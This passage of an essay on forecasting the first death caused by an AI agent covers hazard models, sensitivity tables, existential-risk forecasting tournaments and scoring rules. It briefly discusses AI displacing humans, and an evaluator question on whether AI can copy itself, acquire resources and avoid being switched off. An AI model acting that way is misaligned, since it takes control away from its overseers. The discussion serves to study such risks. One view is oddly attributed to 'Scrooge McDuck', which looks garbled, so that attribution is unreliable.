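The two Metaculus forecasts suggest that forecasters have an *α* of roughly 0.5 in mind. An 80 percent chance of passing the lower threshold corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.61, and a 40 percent chance of passing the higher one corresponds to 0.51. The hazard is therefore about 3.2 times as large when the death threshold is a tenth as high. This calculation ignores the financial thresholds, which differ by a factor of 200. The groups of forecasters also differ, since 100 more people had answered the question with the lower threshold.

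Scrooge McDuck also describes a rival view that AI might go from causing a few deaths in self-driving cars to killing everyone within a few years, with little in between. He doubts that anyone has enough evidence to predict such a large departure from the usual pattern. But agents could depart from it less extremely, because thousands of copies of the same agent can make the same mistake on the same day. If a faulty update caused agents in many hospitals to delete patients from surgical lists, the first fatal event could kill dozens of people, with no earlier death as a warning.

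## Why forecasters disagree

Two people may give different dates for the first death caused by AI because they count different events or because they expect different things to happen. Someone who says it happened in 2016 and someone who expects it in 2032 could agree about every fact, if the first counts Joshua Brown's crash and the second counts only deaths caused by agents. To find out, they can each mark which of several cases count, such as Brown's crash, Bowen Wan's death and the patient whom an agent deletes from a surgical list. If they mark different cases, they disagree at least partly about definitions. If they mark the same cases but still give different dates, they disagree about what has happened or what will happen.

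Wording can change a forecast even when the meaning stays almost the same. In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI scientists about when machines would outdo human workers. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median answer was 2061 when she asked about "every task" and 2138 when she asked about every occupation. He suspects that many of the scientists had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot.

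### How far each input moves the date

The baseline in the table is the invented hazard from earlier examples. The chance of a first agent-caused death starts at 2 percent a year and doubles every year, and people recognise the death at once, which puts the median date 4.6 years away. Each row changes only one input. All the values are illustrative.

| Input | Change that brings the date forward | Median | Change that delays it | Median |
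|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Authorised work done badly also counts, which makes deaths ten times as common | 1.8 years | Only killing someone as an obstacle counts, which is one death in 20 | 8.9 years |
| Starting rate | 20 percent a year | 1.8 years | 0.2 percent a year | 7.9 years |
| Growth in exposure | Doubles every six months | 2.8 years | Stops after two years | 9.6 years |
| Physical access | The share of tasks that can hurt someone also doubles every year | 2.8 years | All the additional tasks are harmless office work | 35 years |
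| Oversight | Supervisors miss three times as many dangerous actions | 3.2 years | Supervisors miss half as many | 5.6 years |
| Recognition | People wrongly blame agents for as many deaths as agents cause | 3.7 years | People recognise one death in five, two years late | 8.9 years |

Changing the definition of a death caused by AI moves the median date by about seven years, slightly more than changing the starting rate a hundredfold does. Forecasters who differ only in their definitions can therefore seem to disagree enormously about how dangerous agents are.

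Physical access has the widest range because the hazard doesn't grow at all under the delaying assumption. Total use of agents still doubles every year, but none of the new tasks can hurt anyone. Oversight has a narrow range only because it changes just once in the table. If it improved steadily every year, it could cancel the growth in exposure.

Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the combined effect of being sceptical about several. If the starting rate is 0.2 percent and growth stops after two years, the median is about 88 years away.

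### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-documented disagreement about AI risk concerns catastrophes, not a first death. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on politics and economics over short periods. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median chances that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

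| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The participants worked in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much. They think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the distant dates. Another possible explanation for the first pattern is that these participants expected the danger to come from AI systems that didn't exist yet.

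Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The fifth of AI experts who did this best put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent instead of 12. This is a reason to trust the lower number if people who understand others' views are also better forecasters, but that fifth was only five people. And superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

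### The follow-up study

In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The other eleven, whom the institute called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Both groups had to find events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

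Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said.

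Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The best question found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

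The two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. They disagreed about how quickly the consequences would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent.

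Several of the sceptics' reasons match inputs in the table. They thought companies would take a long time to adopt AI (growth in exposure), that AI would need much better robots to do great harm (physical access), and that people would notice the danger and respond (oversight). They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see real demonstrations of harm. Someone with that attitude will probably start with a low rate for agents too, since no agent is known to have killed anyone.

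### From mass death to a single death

Many of the sceptics' strongest arguments don't apply to a first death. They pointed out that killing everyone is extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go after them. These obstacles wouldn't prevent the death of one patient whose scheduled operation an AI agent had deleted. Society could also respond strongly enough to stop a catastrophe partway through, but the first death might be what triggers that response.

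The institute's participants disagreed less about smaller events:

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030 | 5% | 0.25% | 20 |
| A "warning shot" by 2030 | 17% | 3% | 6 |

The nearer deadlines probably don't explain the smaller ratios, because in the original tournament the two sides were further apart for 2030 than for 2100. If the pattern continues, they would disagree by less than a factor of six about a single death. In the baseline example, dividing the starting rate by six delays the median by only about two and a half years.

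Some of the disagreement about catastrophic risk also applies to the first death. A forecaster who expects slow adoption and good safeguards has reason to expect both a late first death and a low risk of catastrophe. But a forecast of 0.01 percent for mass death by 2030 is almost no help in predicting whether an agent will have killed one person by then.

### What is known about accuracy

Most research on forecasting accuracy covers political questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study of longer forecasts, by Philip Tetlock and others. It found that experts' 25-year forecasts were still more accurate than a simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some kinds of questions. But they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts, and the study covered slow changes in world politics, not new technologies.

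The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Participants had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance of the progress that AI made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

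This might suggest that forecasters will also predict too late a date for the first agent-caused death. But the same people overestimated progress in green technology, expecting far more machines capturing carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than there were, and cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity than there was. Agents' physical access depends on both software and equipment, so it could grow more slowly than their test scores.

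Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk a participant saw, so readers can't use the results to decide which side to believe about 2100. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. As far as anyone knows, the same rule would have been right about agent-caused deaths in every year so far, but it would fail to predict the first one.

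Grace's surveys show that one accurate set of forecasts is weak evidence of forecasting skill. By Alexander's count, the AI scientists she surveyed in 2016 expected six milestones too early and six too late, which is about as good as a median forecast can be. When she repeated the survey in 2022, all nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 came earlier than the scientists expected, and some had already happened when they answered. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed, though the scientists had expected those five to take four to ten years.

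Alexander suspects that people tend to keep saying a hard problem is the same number of years away, whatever the year. Their answers look good if progress arrives on time. For a first death, a forecast date that keeps receding can be reasonable. If the hazard is a constant 2 percent a year, the median date stays 35 years away until a death happens. If the hazard doubles every year, as in the baseline, a year without a death should delay the median date by only about three weeks. A forecaster who accepts the doubling but still says "about five years" every year needs another reason, such as having lowered their estimate of the rate.

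*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people can foresee a technology without being able to predict when it will arrive. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first test was six years away. It also notes that between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI moved from 2049 to 2033. A forecaster could likewise be almost sure that an AI agent will eventually kill someone and still give a very wide range of dates.

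### Gut feelings and numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling". The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* give that view some support. At least one of the two AI researchers at the extremes must be badly wrong, since Yann LeCun calls a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99 percent.

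But putting the same opinions into words would make them look more alike than they are. One of the sceptics in the follow-up study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who thought the risk was 30 percent would presumably call it high too, and the two could miss that their estimates differed thirtyfold. Numerical forecasts can also be combined. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's.

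Hinton's remark applies less to forecasts of a first death than to forecasts of extinction, because forecasters could replace some of their guesses with counts if AI companies published the data. Until then, a date for the first agent-caused death is also mostly a gut feeling, and a forecaster should show that uncertainty by giving a range of rates.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risks, partly because it takes so long to find out who was right. Forecasting the first death caused by AI has the same problem if a forecaster gives only a date, since a median of 2040 can't be checked much before 2040.

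It helps if forecasters instead give a hazard *h* for each year. A common rule then gives a score of ln(1 − *h*) for a year without a death and ln(*h*) for the year of the first death. Both are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. The scores through the year of the first death add up to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the first death happening that year, so scoring year by year loses no information.

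The table shows how likely a quiet record is under four forecasts:

| Quiet years | 0.2% a year | 2% a year | 20% a year | 2%, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 94% | 51% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 90% | 33% | 41% |
| 7 | 98.6% | 87% | 21% | 2.6% |

Dividing one forecaster's entry by another's compares the two. Someone who found both equally credible at the start should, after five years without a death, think the constant 2 percent forecast about 2.8 times as likely to be right as the constant 20 percent forecast. If the first death then came in the sixth year, the ratio would shift by a factor of ten, making the 20 percent forecast about 3.6 times as likely to be right.

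Years without a death caused by AI would help forecasters tell whether the annual risk is growing, but would do little to distinguish one small constant risk from another. After seven such years, a constant 2 percent risk would be 34 times as credible as one that starts at 2 percent and keeps doubling. It would take about 38 such years to make a constant 0.2 percent risk even twice as credible as a constant 2 percent risk. Forecasters could therefore settle within a decade whether the risk is growing as fast as in the baseline, but they might not settle in their lifetimes whether a steady risk is small or tiny.

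The score must use forecasts that people recorded in advance, because otherwise forecasters can lower their number every December. Forecasters can also learn from related events that come sooner. If evaluators have not found the dangerous abilities described in the follow-up study by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25 to about 23 percent. For agents, forecasters could answer a similar question about the first serious injury.

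### Deaths that come to light late

All of this assumes that if no death is known in a given year, none occurred. Suppose five years pass without a known death, and the 2 percent forecaster leads the 20 percent forecaster by 2.8 to 1. Investigators then discover that an AI agent killed a hospital patient in the third year. The correct record is two years without a death followed by a year with one, which puts the 20 percent forecaster ahead by almost 7 to 1.

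Late recognition makes the most recent years look safer than they were, and growth in exposure makes this worse. Suppose people recognise 20 percent of agent-caused deaths by the end of the year they happen, 50 percent by the end of the next year and 80 percent by the end of the year after. With constant exposure, three years without a known death provide as much evidence as one and a half years confirmed to have had no deaths. If exposure doubles each year, more than half of it falls in the latest year, when few deaths have had time to be recognised. The three years then provide only 37 percent of the evidence they seem to.

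A scoring rule can allow for late reporting by using the date of the death instead of the date of the news, and by treating each year without a reported death as provisional for, say, three years. It should also allow for a rush of old cases once one death becomes famous, because hospitals and companies will search their records for others. The known total could then jump even if the risk hasn't changed. Some of those deaths might be earlier than the famous one, just as Robert Williams died before the worker whose death federal researchers called the first.
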